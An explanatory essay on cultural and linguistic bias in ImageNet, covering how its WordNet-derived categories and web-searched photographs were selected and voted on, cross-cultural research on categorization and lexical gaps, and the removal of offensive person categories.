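# Cultural and linguistic bias in ImageNet: its categories, its photographs and their effect on computer vision

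## What is ImageNet, and how were its categories and photographs chosen?

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with the name of something it shows. A team at Princeton University presented the first part in 2009, and researchers in computer vision, the study of programs that interpret images, have trained and tested their models on it ever since. The labels come from WordNet, an English lexical database also developed at Princeton. The team found the photographs on the web through image search engines and paid tens of thousands of people online to check them.

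The name ImageNet refers to two datasets. ImageNet-21K, the full collection, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. ImageNet-1K is a selection of 1,000 categories with 1,281,167 training images, and its list of categories has not changed since 2012. Researchers who write that they trained a model "on ImageNet" usually mean ImageNet-1K, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. Any claim about bias has to specify which dataset it concerns, because the organisers chose the 1,000 categories by a separate procedure and for different purposes.

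### What researchers use it for

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and gives a score to each category on a fixed list. Its builders train it on labelled photographs instead of writing rules for telling, say, dogs from cats. They repeatedly compare its scores with the labels and slightly adjust its internal numbers so that the right category tends to score higher. Then they measure its accuracy on photographs that they kept out of the training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label gets the highest score, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest. Top-5 accuracy makes allowance for photographs that show several objects. A picture labelled "desk" may also show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, which are all ImageNet categories, so ranking "monitor" first is hardly a mistake.

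Because the list of categories is fixed, a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K can only assign a photograph one of 1,000 names. If the photograph shows something outside the list, the classifier still assigns it one of those names, which will be wrong.

ImageNet became the field's standard benchmark through a yearly competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), which ran from 2010 to 2017. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports 35 entries in the first year and 172 in 2016. Over the same years, the top-5 error (100% minus the top-5 accuracy) fell from 28% to 3%, according to *Where have we been?* (Fei-Fei and Deng, 2017), a talk by two of the dataset's founders. (Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, publishes as L. Fei-Fei.) The biggest advance came in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with many layers,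 beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points and led the field to adopt that method.

The other major use is pretraining. Labelled photographs are expensive, and most practical tasks have few of them. So engineers first train a network on ImageNet, then replace its last layer, which produces the 1,000 scores, and continue training on the small dataset for the task at hand, a step called fine-tuning. The inner layers, which learned from ImageNet to pick out edges, textures and parts of objects, carry over. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) lists some of the tasks researchers have approached this way, including finding objects in a scene, recognising what people are doing, writing captions and estimating depth from a single photograph. According to Fei-Fei and Deng, most of this work pretrained on the 1,000-category subset rather than the full collection.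 A bias in those categories could therefore affect a system that never outputs an ImageNet label, though it is hard to test whether it does.

The competition has ended, but researchers still use ImageNet-1K to evaluate models. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, called it a gold standard for this purpose and counted more than 76,000 citations of the 2009 paper by November 2024.

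### Three things "bias" can mean

Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021), in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, observe that most critics of datasets have examined the contents and found some groups badly under-represented, while few have examined the norms and assumptions behind the datasets. These two kinds of inquiry are easily confused when the dataset is ImageNet. Calling ImageNet culturally biased may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

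Critics may object to which concepts ImageNet's list of categories includes. If the list has no category for the basket table an Ethiopian family eats at, a model won't learn the table's name, however many photographs from Addis Ababa are added.

The bias may instead be in where the photographs come from. People cook on stoves in every country, so the category "stove" is not itself culturally narrow, but its photographs might all show kitchens in a few rich countries.

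Bias may also concern what a typical example looks like. Psychologists call the member of a category that people regard as most typical its prototype, and prototypes can differ between cultures. "Bread" may bring to mind a sliced loaf or a flatbread. This problem is related to where the pictures come from but distinct from it, because photographs from a hundred countries could still show the same prototype if the search engines in all of them ranked the same kind of picture first. Fixing one problem can therefore leave the others in place. For example, adding categories does not change where the photographs come from.

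Each stage in the making of ImageNet could have introduced at least one of these biases. The procedure is enough to identify where a bias could have entered, but finding out whether it did, and how strongly, requires measurement.

### Choosing the concepts

WordNet began in 1985 under the psychologist George Miller, who wanted a lexical database consistent with theories of how people store concepts in memory. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that stands for one concept. The word "crane" belongs to two synsets, one for the bird and one for the machine. Every synset has a short definition, called a gloss, and links to other synsets. The most important link among nouns is "is a", as in "a coffee table is a table". Following these links upward from "husky" leads through working dog, dog, canine, carnivore and placental to mammal. WordNet sorts more than 150,000 words into some 117,000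 synsets, about 80,000 of which are nouns.

Deng, Dong and colleagues, in *ImageNet* (2009), set out to fill most of the noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 clean pictures each, about 50 million in total. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original, described the goal as illustrating English nouns. ImageNet's list of things in the world was therefore openly a list of English words from the start.

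The 2009 paper uses "whippet" as its worked example. WordNet defines a whippet as a "small slender dog of greyhound type developed in England" and places the synset below "greyhound" and "dog". The whippet could have a category in ImageNet because English has a word for the breed and WordNet's editors recorded it.

The first release covered only part of WordNet. It included twelve subtrees, each consisting of a high-level synset and everything below it: mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian, vehicle, furniture, musical instrument, geological formation, tool, flower and fruit. Together they contained 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images. Mammals and birds made up 2,042 of the synsets and almost half of the photographs. Clothing, cooked dishes and buildings, which vary more visibly between cultures than mammals do, came later.

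If English speakers had no name for a thing, or only a phrase that no lexicographer had recorded, it had no synset and so could not become an ImageNet category. A list drawn from English may also make fine distinctions that other languages do not. The 2009 release already had 147 categories of dog. Deng and colleagues presented this density as a strength and contrasted it with the ESP game, an online game in which two players label the same picture and score when their words match. Players tend to choose labels at what psychologists call the basic level, the level of naming people use most readily, such as "bird" rather than "vertebrate" or "sparrow". ImageNet includes much more specific categories, where the distinctions between kinds of things come from a reference work rather than everyday speech.

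In slides for the 2012 challenge, ImageNet's organisers wrote that WordNet's idiosyncrasies "may be less critical" because categorisation was not the only goal. This is a fair defence if the list of categories only serves to compare algorithms, since every competitor uses the same odd list, but it is weaker once the list becomes the vocabulary of models that people put to use.

The team removed some synsets by hand or by rule, including those whose gloss contained a word such as "slur". About a fifth of the 2009 synsets had very few images, sometimes because there were few pictures of them online ("vespertilian bat") and sometimes because a photograph could not show whether something belonged to the category ("two-year-old horse"). A WordNet concept could therefore be well represented only if people had photographed it and posted the pictures with recognisable captions.

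### Finding candidate photographs

The team queried several image search engines with the synonyms in each synset. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand images per query, and earlier work had estimated that only around 10% of image search results were accurate. The team therefore needed roughly 10,000 candidates per synset to end up with 500 to 1,000 good pictures, which was more than a single query could supply.

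Deng and colleagues expanded the queries in two ways. First, they added a word from a synset higher in the hierarchy if that word also appeared in the gloss. For the whippet, they searched for "whippet", "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". The added word also helps to specify the meaning. Adding "dog" to "boxer", for example, excludes most pictures of athletes. Second, they translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using wordnets that other researchers had built for those languages. Because a wordnet links concepts as well as words, a query for the bird called a crane is less likely to become a query for the machine. Fei-Fei's *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (2010) gives the example of the German shepherd, with English synonyms including "German police dog" and "Alsatian", followed by "ovejero alemán", "pastore tedesco"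 and the Chinese name. After removing duplicates, they had an average of over 10,000 candidate images per synset.

Translating the queries widened the pool of photographs but did not change the list of concepts. A Chinese query for "whippet" might bring in a photograph of a whippet from Shanghai, but it could not add a Chinese concept that WordNet lacks. Three of the four named languages are European, though Spanish is also spoken in most of Latin America, and the list omits Hindi, Arabic and Swahili. Deng and colleagues do not report what share of the final images came from translated queries, so the list of languages is weak evidence of how much variety translation added.

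The language of a search query can change which pictures it returns. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images*, Massouh (2018) tried to rebuild ImageNet-1K automatically from the web and ran into the same shortage of results. Google returned 700 images for "Jay bird" and an entirely new set for "Jay pájaro", which uses the Spanish word for bird. The search engine matched the query against each image's file name and surrounding text, without translating it. This example shows how mostly English queries would favour pictures from English-language pages, but it covers one query on one search engine, several years after the ImageNet team collected its images, and doesn't show how large the effect was.

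The ranking of results within each language also mattered because, with a cap of a few hundred images per query, only the top results entered the pool. If an engine favoured much-visited pages, or pictures that show the object alone and well lit, ImageNet would contain more of them, which could affect both where its pictures come from and which examples look typical. The engines' accuracy also varied widely between concepts. Fei-Fei reported that 26% of the candidates were correct on average across 1,180 mammal synsets, more than the 10% the team had planned for. The figure was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin and 4% for the walrus, but only 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar, so a pool of 10,000 fanaloka candidates would contain only a hundred usable photographs.

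Deng and colleagues wanted diverse images, by which they meant variable appearance, position, viewpoint and pose, with cluttered backgrounds and partly hidden objects. To measure this diversity, they averaged all the pictures in a synset into a single image and saved it as a losslessly compressed file. The more the pictures differ, the closer their average is to a grey blur, and the smaller the file. For four animals (elephant, okapi, panda and platypus), ImageNet's average images gave smaller files than those of Caltech101, an older dataset. The measure doesn't take country or culture into account, so a set of photographs all taken in one country could still score as highly diverse.

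### Checking the photographs by vote

Most of the candidate images were wrong, so people had to check every one. Fei-Fei once calculated how long this would take for 40,000 synsets with 10,000 candidates each. With three people checking each image, at two images a second, it came to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years. In the summer of 2008, the team found a solution in Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. ImageNet had no images in July 2008, 3 million by that December, and 11 million in more than 15,000 synsets by April 2010.

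A worker labeling photographs for the whippet synset saw its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate photographs. The instructions were to click on every picture that contained a whippet, even if the dog was partly hidden or there were many other things in the picture. Some workers skipped the definition, so the team added a quiz on it. One of Fei-Fei's examples of a word that needed the quiz is "box", meaning an area on a ball field where the batter, catcher or coaches stand. To vote well on that synset, a worker has to read English and know something about baseball.

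Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on how hard the concept was. The paper illustrates the difficulty with six randomly chosen workers who looked for a Burmese cat in three pictures. They agreed on one of the pictures, split four to two on another and three to three on the remaining one. To deal with this, the team first drew a random sample of images for each synset and had at least ten people vote on every image in it. From those votes they computed a table with the probability that an image is good, given the votes so far. Deng and colleagues printed it for two synsets:

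| Votes so far | Probability that the image is good: "cat" | Probability that the image is good: "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| three yes | 99% | 90% |
| two yes | 97% | 83% |
| one yes | 85% | 69% |
| two yes, one no | 85% | 68% |
| one yes, one no | 46% | 49% |
| one no | 7% | 23% |
| two no | 2% | 12% |

For the remaining candidates, voting continued until the probability reached a threshold the team had set in advance. The paper does not give its value. If it was 95%, two unanimous yes votes would admit a picture to "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat". Whippets presumably also needed more votes than cats, since a layperson can easily mistake one for a small greyhound. A photograph that passed received the label "whippet", the name of the synset whose query had found it.

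Majority voting is meant to remove disagreement. This does no harm when the disagreement comes from carelessness, but when people mean different things by a word, the majority's meaning becomes the label and the label does not record the split. The probabilities do not prevent this. The paper does not explain how the team decided which images in the initial sample were truly good, but the team appears to have treated the verdict of the ten or more voters as correct. If so, a minority reading of "bread" would count as an error from the outset, and the selection would favor the majority's prototype.

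Voters could only confirm or reject pictures that a search engine had returned for a given label. They could not add pictures it had missed or choose a different label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of this process in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*. Voters never learned which other categories existed, so someone who did not know that "greyhound" was a separate category had little reason to reject a greyhound under "whippet". When the researchers showed 10,000 ImageNet-1K images to new annotators and let them choose between labels, they found that 2,156 of the images contained objects from at least two categories. For 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the labelled one. Voters could also miss search errors. Kisel and colleagues ran a modern model over the training images for "tiger cat", which WordNet defines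 as a cat with a striped coat, and the model classed nearly a quarter of them as tigers.

These findings seem hard to reconcile with the accuracy that the team reported. For the 2009 paper, an independent group of people checked the images of 80 synsets and found 99.7% of them correct. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 test images from ImageNet-1K and found five errors, which gives the same percentage. Part of the explanation may be that it is easier for a label to be acceptable than to be the best one. Even a perfect score would not measure cultural bias, because a picture of a stove is correctly labelled "stove" no matter whose stove it is.

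### Who the annotators were

The available documents contain little information about the Mechanical Turk workers who contributed to ImageNet. Deng and colleagues mention only that Mechanical Turk has a global user base. Fei-Fei Li put the number of workers at more than 25,000 for 2008 to 2009, and she and Deng later gave a total of 49,000 from 167 countries.

The count of countries is compatible with almost any distribution of workers. Forty-five thousand of those workers could have lived in two countries and the other four thousand in the remaining 165. Neither talk breaks the total down by country. The 2010 talk included charts of the demography of Mechanical Turk workers, credited to Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, but they describe the marketplace as a whole and not the people who worked on ImageNet. Counting workers also doesn't show how much each country influenced the results,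 since a few very active people can cast most of the votes. That would require the number of votes by country for each synset, which the published accounts do not contain. Even if the votes had been perfectly balanced across countries, the workers would have been choosing among pictures that search engines had already selected.

### From 21,841 categories to 1,000

The list of 1,000 ImageNet-1K categories in general use is not a random sample of the full collection, though accounts of ImageNet often describe it as one. That description is only partly right for the list that preceded it.

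Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the challenge's categories were chosen. Throughout the challenge, no category on the list could be an ancestor of another. "Dog" and "whippet" cannot both appear, because a whippet is a dog. A chosen synset can still have more specific synsets below it, which the challenge ignores, so some descriptions are wrong to say that every category sits at the very bottom of the hierarchy. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers picked synsets at random from those ImageNet then had, then checked the selection by hand to make sure the categories were not too obscure.

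In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the competition's 1,000 categories. They had added a task in which a program had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, and some categories, such as "New Zealand beach", were hard to draw a box around. The replacements were categories for which ImageNet already had boxes. In 2012 the organisers replaced another 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The list then stayed the same, with 120 dog breeds on it.

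Only 639 categories appeared in all of the first five competitions. More than a third of the final list was therefore added after the random draw, through deliberate choices made to suit the contest. The draw was random, but only from the part of WordNet that the team had illustrated by then, so it reproduced the skew in that part.

The filter for obscure concepts depends on who applies it, since a dish or tool unknown in New Jersey may be common in Lagos. Russakovsky and colleagues describe this step but give no test for obscurity and do not say who applied it. A cultural preference could have entered the list of concepts at this point without anyone intending it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* says the reasons for the exact choice of the 1,000 categories are "not entirely clear". That is true of the individual categories, although the general procedure is documented. The book also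 notes that the result is lopsided, with more than 100 dog breeds and only three categories for people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Kisel and colleagues ask whether a list on which more than a tenth of the entries are dog breeds reflects human experience or the outlook of dog owners, and a similar question could be asked about the inclusion of baseball player.

The training photographs for the 1,000 categories came from ImageNet. For the validation set (50,000 images, on which researchers usually report their accuracy) and the test set (100,000), the organisers collected new photographs up to three years later, using the same kinds of query, the same translations and the same voting. This is good practice for a competition, since it tests programs on photographs like those they learned from, but any bias in the training photographs is likely to recur in the validation and test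 photographs. A model that had learned to recognise only the stoves of rich countries would lose very little accuracy on a test that showed only such stoves, and its ImageNet score would not show how it does elsewhere.

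## How well do ImageNet's categories fit other languages and cultures?

Psychologists and anthropologists have found that people everywhere sort objects, plants and animals by similar principles, but differ in how finely they sort them and in which examples they find typical. ImageNet's list of English nouns therefore doesn't suit all languages and cultures equally well. Few studies have tried to measure this mismatch in ImageNet itself, and those have done so rather indirectly.

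### Basic levels and prototypes

The same object can be called a kitchen chair, a chair or a piece of furniture, but most people use the basic-level name, "chair". *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) proposes that people favour this level because its categories differ most from each other. Pieces of furniture have little in common, so a listener learns little about an object from the word "furniture". Kitchen chairs have a lot in common, but they share nearly all of it with living-room chairs.

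The researchers expressed this idea through cue validity. The validity of a cue for a category is the conditional probability that something belongs to the category, given that it has the cue. Feathers are a good cue for "bird" because few other things have them. Adding up the validities of all a category's attributes gives a total for the category, and this total is highest at the basic level. (It is a sum of probabilities, so it can exceed 1.)

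To test the account, they gave 200 students the names of things and asked them to list each thing's attributes. There were 90 names, at three levels of generality. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Judges then corrected the lists. The table shows how many attributes remained for four of the nine hierarchies, averaged over several examples at the two lower levels.

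| Hierarchy | General | Middle | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| tool, hammer, claw hammer | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| tree, oak, white oak | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| bird, eagle, bald eagle | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture and tools, the number of attributes that students listed jumped at the middle level and barely rose at the most specific level. The researchers had expected the same for trees and birds, but the students already listed most of the attributes at the top level. So the basic level for these city dwellers was "tree" rather than "oak".

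People also use basic-level names more than any others. When 30 three-year-olds named pictures, all but one of their 270 answers were basic-level names. American Sign Language appears to have fewer fixed signs for objects than English has words. In the study, it had signs for 90% of the basic-level categories outside biology, but for only 33% of the more general categories and 8% of the more specific ones. If other languages follow this pattern, ImageNet's most specific categories are the least likely to have equivalents in them.

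Members of a single category also differ in how typical they seem. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, proposed that prototypical members share the most attributes with other members and the fewest with members of rival categories. Rosch and colleagues suspected that their students did not see a palm first of all as a tree because it was too unlike other trees. That presumably depends on which trees a person grew up with, and someone from a coral island would find an oak less typical than a palm.

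Rosch and colleagues claimed only that the principle by which categories form is universal. They expected the content of categories to vary with the environment and with what people know about it. Most students in their study treated "airplane" as a basic-level category, but one participant, a former airplane mechanic, could list many more attributes, handled the engines of different types differently, and pictured planes from underneath. People from the same country can therefore differ in their basic level, so a category that is too fine for one person is not necessarily foreign to that person's culture.

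### Naming plants in Chiapas and California

The students' answers about trees conflicted with what anthropologists had found. Brent Berlin studied plant names among the Tzeltal Maya of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, and described a series of ranks that Atran (1998) considers universal in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*: kingdom ("plant"), life form ("tree"), generic species ("oak"), folk-specific ("white oak") and varietal ("swamp white oak"). In small-scale societies, people most readily learn and use names at the rank of "oak", one step below the level that Rosch's students preferred. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) applies this research to ImageNet and gives the example of a vine for which Tzeltal speakers choose a more specific noun than American undergraduates do.

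In *Conceptual organization*, Medin and Waxman consider several explanations. The students may have known little about plants. Central American forests also contain more species than a temperate city, so people there have more to tell apart. The methods may also have affected the results, since Berlin relied heavily on naming and Rosch's group more on perceptual tasks. Observations of children naming plants in Chiapas and in Berkeley suggest a real cultural difference, but Medin and Waxman call these results preliminary.

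Medin, Atran and others told people that, for example, downy woodpeckers have a certain enzyme, and asked how likely it was that all woodpeckers, all birds or all animals have it. Confidence fell most between woodpeckers and birds, both among undergraduates near Chicago and among Itzaj Maya in Guatemala, who know their forest far better and were asked about local species. Even Americans who would call a woodpecker a "bird" expected woodpeckers to be alike inside, so the two groups reasoned at the same level whatever names they would have used. ImageNet, however, attaches names to pictures, so it is affected by differences in naming.

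Culture has more influence on categories below the rank of generic species. Atran writes that whether people subdivide a species depends on its importance to them, and that the subdivisions may not match visible differences. The Itzaj distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, though the red appears no redder. They prefer the deeper grain of the red, and Lowland Maya traditionally associate red with the east wind, which brings rain. In Berlin's scheme, "dog" is a generic species and "poodle" is one rank down. ImageNet's dog breeds therefore fall below the generic species, where there is little reason to expect different cultures to agree.

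### Counting languages on Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how widely ImageNet-1K's concepts are known. They matched each synset by hand to its Wikipedia page and checked which languages have that page. Most of the concepts had pages in 30 or fewer languages, although Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and only a few were close to universal. Most of the languages were from Europe and Asia, and counting language families instead of languages gave a similar result. They concluded that many of the concepts are familiar to English speakers but may be exotic or unknown elsewhere.

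The count is a loose measure of familiarity. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and its Swahili edition is much smaller than its Swedish one, although Swahili has many times as many speakers. People in Dar es Salaam know what a bus is even if the Swahili edition has no article about it. An article doesn't show that a concept is familiar either, because encyclopedias also describe foreign things, such as instruments their readers don't know. The count also ignores how many people speak each language. The 30 most widely spoken languages would reach most of humanity, so "30 or fewer" could describe a concept that billions of people know.

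Liu and colleagues compared ImageNet's concepts with those that native speakers of five languages had picked for a new dataset, MaRVL. Missing Wikipedia articles affect both lists, but MaRVL's concepts appeared in more languages, so small Wikipedias alone cannot explain ImageNet's low counts. However, the speakers were told to choose common things and, where possible, to supply a Wikipedia link, and both instructions push the count up. A list of everyday English words might have done well for the same reason. The measurement is good evidence that ImageNet-1K contains many concepts of narrow interest, but weaker evidence that they are narrow because they are Western.

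### How specific the labels are

Liu and colleagues also argued that ImageNet's labels are more specific than the names people use. They took 447 ImageNet concepts for which an earlier study had recorded what people called the objects in the pictures. For each concept, they counted the links on the shortest path from the ImageNet label to the top of WordNet's hierarchy, and did the same for the everyday name. This count, called depth, is usually greater for more specific synsets. The ImageNet labels had a mean depth of 10.61 and the everyday names 8.92. The variances were 6.13 and 3.94 (standard deviations of about 2.5 and 2.0), so the two distributions overlap a good deal.

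A difference of 1.69 links is hard to interpret because WordNet's branches are uneven. In version 3.0, "dog" is eight links below the top synset, "entity", because one path goes through "domestic animal". "Wolf" is 13 links below it, because its path goes through "canine", "carnivore", "placental" and the other zoological groups. The two words are about equally ordinary, yet their depths differ by three times the average gap that Liu and colleagues found. The direction of their result is more reliable than its size, because they compared two names for the same object, which will often lie on the same branch, and because the everyday names were also less deep when they measured the longest path instead of the shortest.

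The everyday names were English, so the comparison shows only that ImageNet is too specific for English speakers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be worse in other cultures, but they offer only an anecdote. English speakers called a koto, a Japanese stringed instrument, an "instrument", while the researchers would expect Japanese people to say "koto". ImageNet's specific label would therefore suit Japanese speakers better. A single average cannot show that the right level of detail for a category varies between countries.

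They write that 147 of ImageNet-1K's categories are kinds of dog and treat this as a result of random selection, but 147 is the count for the 2009 release of the full ImageNet. ImageNet-1K has about 120 breeds, most of which the contest's organisers added on purpose, so the large number of dogs is due more to the contest's design than to English vocabulary.

### Words that other languages lack

Wikipedia pages and WordNet depths only describe concepts already on the list. Finding concepts that an English list would miss requires starting from another language. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) defines a lexical gap as a concept that has no single-word equivalent in a given language, even if speakers can express it with a phrase. Arabic has no single word for "cousin", and English has none for a father's brother, *ʿamm* in Arabic.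 Some linguists also accept set phrases as equivalents, which leaves fewer gaps.

Researchers have mapped these gaps most widely for family relationships. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (2022) reports 37,370 gaps in 699 languages, about 53 per language, inferred automatically from anthropological records, dictionaries and native speakers' answers. But these gaps matter little to a collection of labelled pictures, because a photograph can't show that a woman is someone's maternal aunt.

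Food is a better test. *Crowdsourcing Lexical Diversity* (Khalilia, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2024) compared English and Arabic food words in both directions. Online workers saw a food word and its definition in one language, then either picked the equivalent from a list in their native language or reported that there was none. Experts checked the results. The study found 1,532 Arabic food concepts for which English has no word and 608 English ones for which Arabic has none. A list drawn from only one of the two languages can therefore miss many concepts, but the totals depend on which words went into the lists, so they do not show that Arabic has the richer vocabulary for food.

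Khalilia and colleagues found 951 more gaps between Indonesian and Banjarese, two languages spoken in Indonesia. If a Jakarta team built an image collection from an Indonesian dictionary, its categories would therefore have a similar problem fitting Banjarese.

Some gaps in food vocabulary involve distinctions that a photograph can't show. One of the Arabic terms means beef from an animal slaughtered in the Islamic way, which looks like any other beef on a plate. Arabic has no word for cider, which Google Translate and ChatGPT translated as "apple juice", but the two drinks might also look the same in a photograph of a glass. The Banjarese *palajau*, however, is a local fruit with no Indonesian name, and a classifier with that category could learn to recognise it. Counts of lexical gaps therefore overstate the number of missing visual categories, though it is hard to say by how much.

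Finding words that have no equivalent in another language usually takes bilingual experts, and Jung and colleagues tried to automate part of the work. They used language models trained on Korean and English, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. For every emotion adjective, they measured how close the nearest word in the other language was. Words without an equivalent had more distant neighbours in 94% of the Korean-to-English set-ups they tried and 97% of the English-to-Korean ones. A classifier using these distances found 18 of the 19 Korean words without an English equivalent and 26 of the 27 English words without a Korean one. Its overall ability to separate words with and without equivalents was more modest, scoring 0.81 and 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would probably also flag many words that do have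 equivalents, so a person would still have to check its results, but from a shorter list. The results may not carry over to names of objects, because emotion words match less closely across languages than words in other domains.

### Why other wordnets resemble the English one

One remedy would be to take categories from wordnets in other languages. According to *A Review of Multilingualism in and for Ontologies* (2022), eight European wordnets followed Princeton's, and those for other languages came later. How much they can add depends on how they were built. *Toward a Better Localization of Princeton WordNet* (Freihat, 2025) describes two methods. In the "merge" method, lexicographers collect synsets from the language's own dictionaries and other sources, then link them to the matching synsets in Princeton WordNet. In the "expand" method, they translate Princeton's synsets directly. Merging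 handles cultural differences better, but expanding takes less work, and Freihat reports that most of the wordnets linked to Princeton's were built by expanding.

An expanded wordnet starts with the English concepts and their hierarchy. When the new language has no word for a concept, the builders can mark a gap, but Jung and colleagues note that most multilingual resources omit such cases or fill them with a loose equivalent. When the new language has a word for something that English does not name, the translators have no English synset to prompt them to add it, which is a worse problem for anyone hoping to extend ImageNet. Khalilia and colleagues make the same criticism of projects that do record gaps, since most of them look for gaps only in the language they translate into.

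Arabic WordNet shows how rough a translated wordnet can be. Its first version, begun in 2006, translated about 9,600 Princeton synsets but had no definitions or example sentences. In revising it, Freihat's team removed 8,751 of its 20,560 synonyms, added 2,726 and marked 236 lexical gaps.

Some wordnets are expanded from a language other than English. IndoWordNet covers 18 languages of India. Its builders created the Hindi part independently, then expanded the others from it, so the Tamil and Assamese wordnets inherit choices made for Hindi. Khalilia and colleagues report that a later project that reworked this material recorded 194,237 synsets and 119,565 lexical gaps across the 18 languages.

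Automation has made expansion faster without removing this limitation. *Generating Concept Lexicalizations via Dictionary-Based Cross-Lingual Sense Projection* (2026) presents ExpandNet, which translates text and assigns the meanings of the original words to their translations. It gave strong results for four language pairs, but according to the paper, this approach is unlikely to produce concepts that the source language has no word for.

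EuroWordNet and the Open Multilingual Wordnet link words that have the same meaning in different languages. *Language Diversity* (2022) criticises such databases for concentrating on what languages share. Newer versions of the Open Multilingual Wordnet use the Collaborative Interlingual Index, which identifies concepts independently of Princeton WordNet, so a concept no longer needs an English synset to be included. The Universal Knowledge Core, a database of more than 1,000 languages, records where a language lacks a word for a concept. It also lets a language have concepts of its own, which move to a shared layer once there is evidence for them in a second language.

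These designs allow for missing concepts, but people still have to identify them. Liu and colleagues decided against choosing their dataset's concepts from other wordnets, because many are translations from English and none marks the basic level. They asked native speakers instead, and about a fifth of the resulting concepts were not in the English WordNet.

### How much is shared, and whether it matters

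Other evidence favours ImageNet's categories, which are all nouns. Freihat's team marked 236 gaps in Arabic WordNet, but 187 were verbs and only 28 were nouns, about 0.4% of the 6,516 noun synsets. The true rate is probably higher across WordNet as a whole, since the original translators covered only a small part of it and may have favoured common concepts. The rate also doesn't account for Arabic nouns that have no English equivalent. Still, it suggests that most of the common things English has a noun for also have a name in Arabic. According to Atran's work, people in all cultures divide plants and animals into groups that biologists generally recognise too, so a category such as "shark" should make sense wherever people know sharks.

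A defender of ImageNet could add that a test of fine distinctions can work with an odd list of categories. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ImageNet's makers never aimed for a universal list. A complete list may not be possible. *Language Diversity* expresses doubt that any model could cover how every language divides up meaning.

Merging categories is a reasonable answer to the complaint that ImageNet's are too fine. The hierarchy records that whippets and greyhounds are dogs, so an engineer can combine the breeds and get a classifier that labels both as "dog". But regrouping the existing 1,000 categories can't add a missing concept. Liu and colleagues mention one, dosa, a South Indian food that is not in WordNet.

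## What happened to ImageNet's categories for people?

Many of WordNet's nouns name kinds of people, and ImageNet-21K had photographs for 2,832 of them. These synsets, called the person subtree, held nearly 1.2 million photographs, about 8% of the collection. Some name things visible in a photograph, such as "beekeeper" or "skier". But WordNet is a dictionary, so it also includes words for ancestry, religion, sexual orientation, bad character and disgrace, and ImageNet had photographs for many of those too. In 2021, after an internal review and public criticism, the ImageNet team removed all but 158 of the person synsets from the version it distributes.

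### How insults became labels

An insult in a dictionary describes how English speakers use a word, but attaching it to a photograph of a stranger makes it a description of that person. WordNet includes moral judgements as well as dated social types, such as "taxi dancer", someone who dances with customers for a fee. ImageNet had a photograph of a man eating a sandwich under "selfish person" and one of a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac".

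The team's 2009 filter searched glosses for only four words, "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" and "slur", so it caught an insult only if WordNet's editors had used one of them in its gloss. Yang and colleagues found that it let through some offensive synsets, and others that listed an offensive synonym. It also did not remove words like "orphan", which need no warning in a dictionary but may hurt when a program applies them to a face.

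The vote on each photograph should have stopped some of this, since a photograph can't show that a person is a kleptomaniac. Yang and colleagues suggest that it didn't because voters tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing, and because search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian", for example, mostly found people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Voters could agree on those pictures, so the costume became part of ImageNet's prototype of a Bahamian.

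### The argument against sorting people

The person subtree drew little public attention until the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen wrote about it. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) describe training a classifier on the person categories alone and putting it online as ImageNet Roulette. The program labelled each face it found in a photograph that a user uploaded. *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019) reported that white users often got absurd occupations (one editor was labelled a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant"), while people of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs. These users' anecdotes give no error rate, but they show that a network trained on such labels will learn them. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers typically used ImageNet to recognise objects.

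Crawford and Paglen regard sorting people into types as a political act, which deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones cannot fix. Training a classifier to recognise a "debtor" or a "snob" assumes that the concept is fixed, that the people it covers share something, and that what they share is visible. They compare the last assumption to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from faces. ImageNet had separate categories for "assistant professor" and "associate professor", though a promotion does not change how a person looks. In their view, no list of human types is neutral, and whoever draws one up decides what other people's pictures mean.

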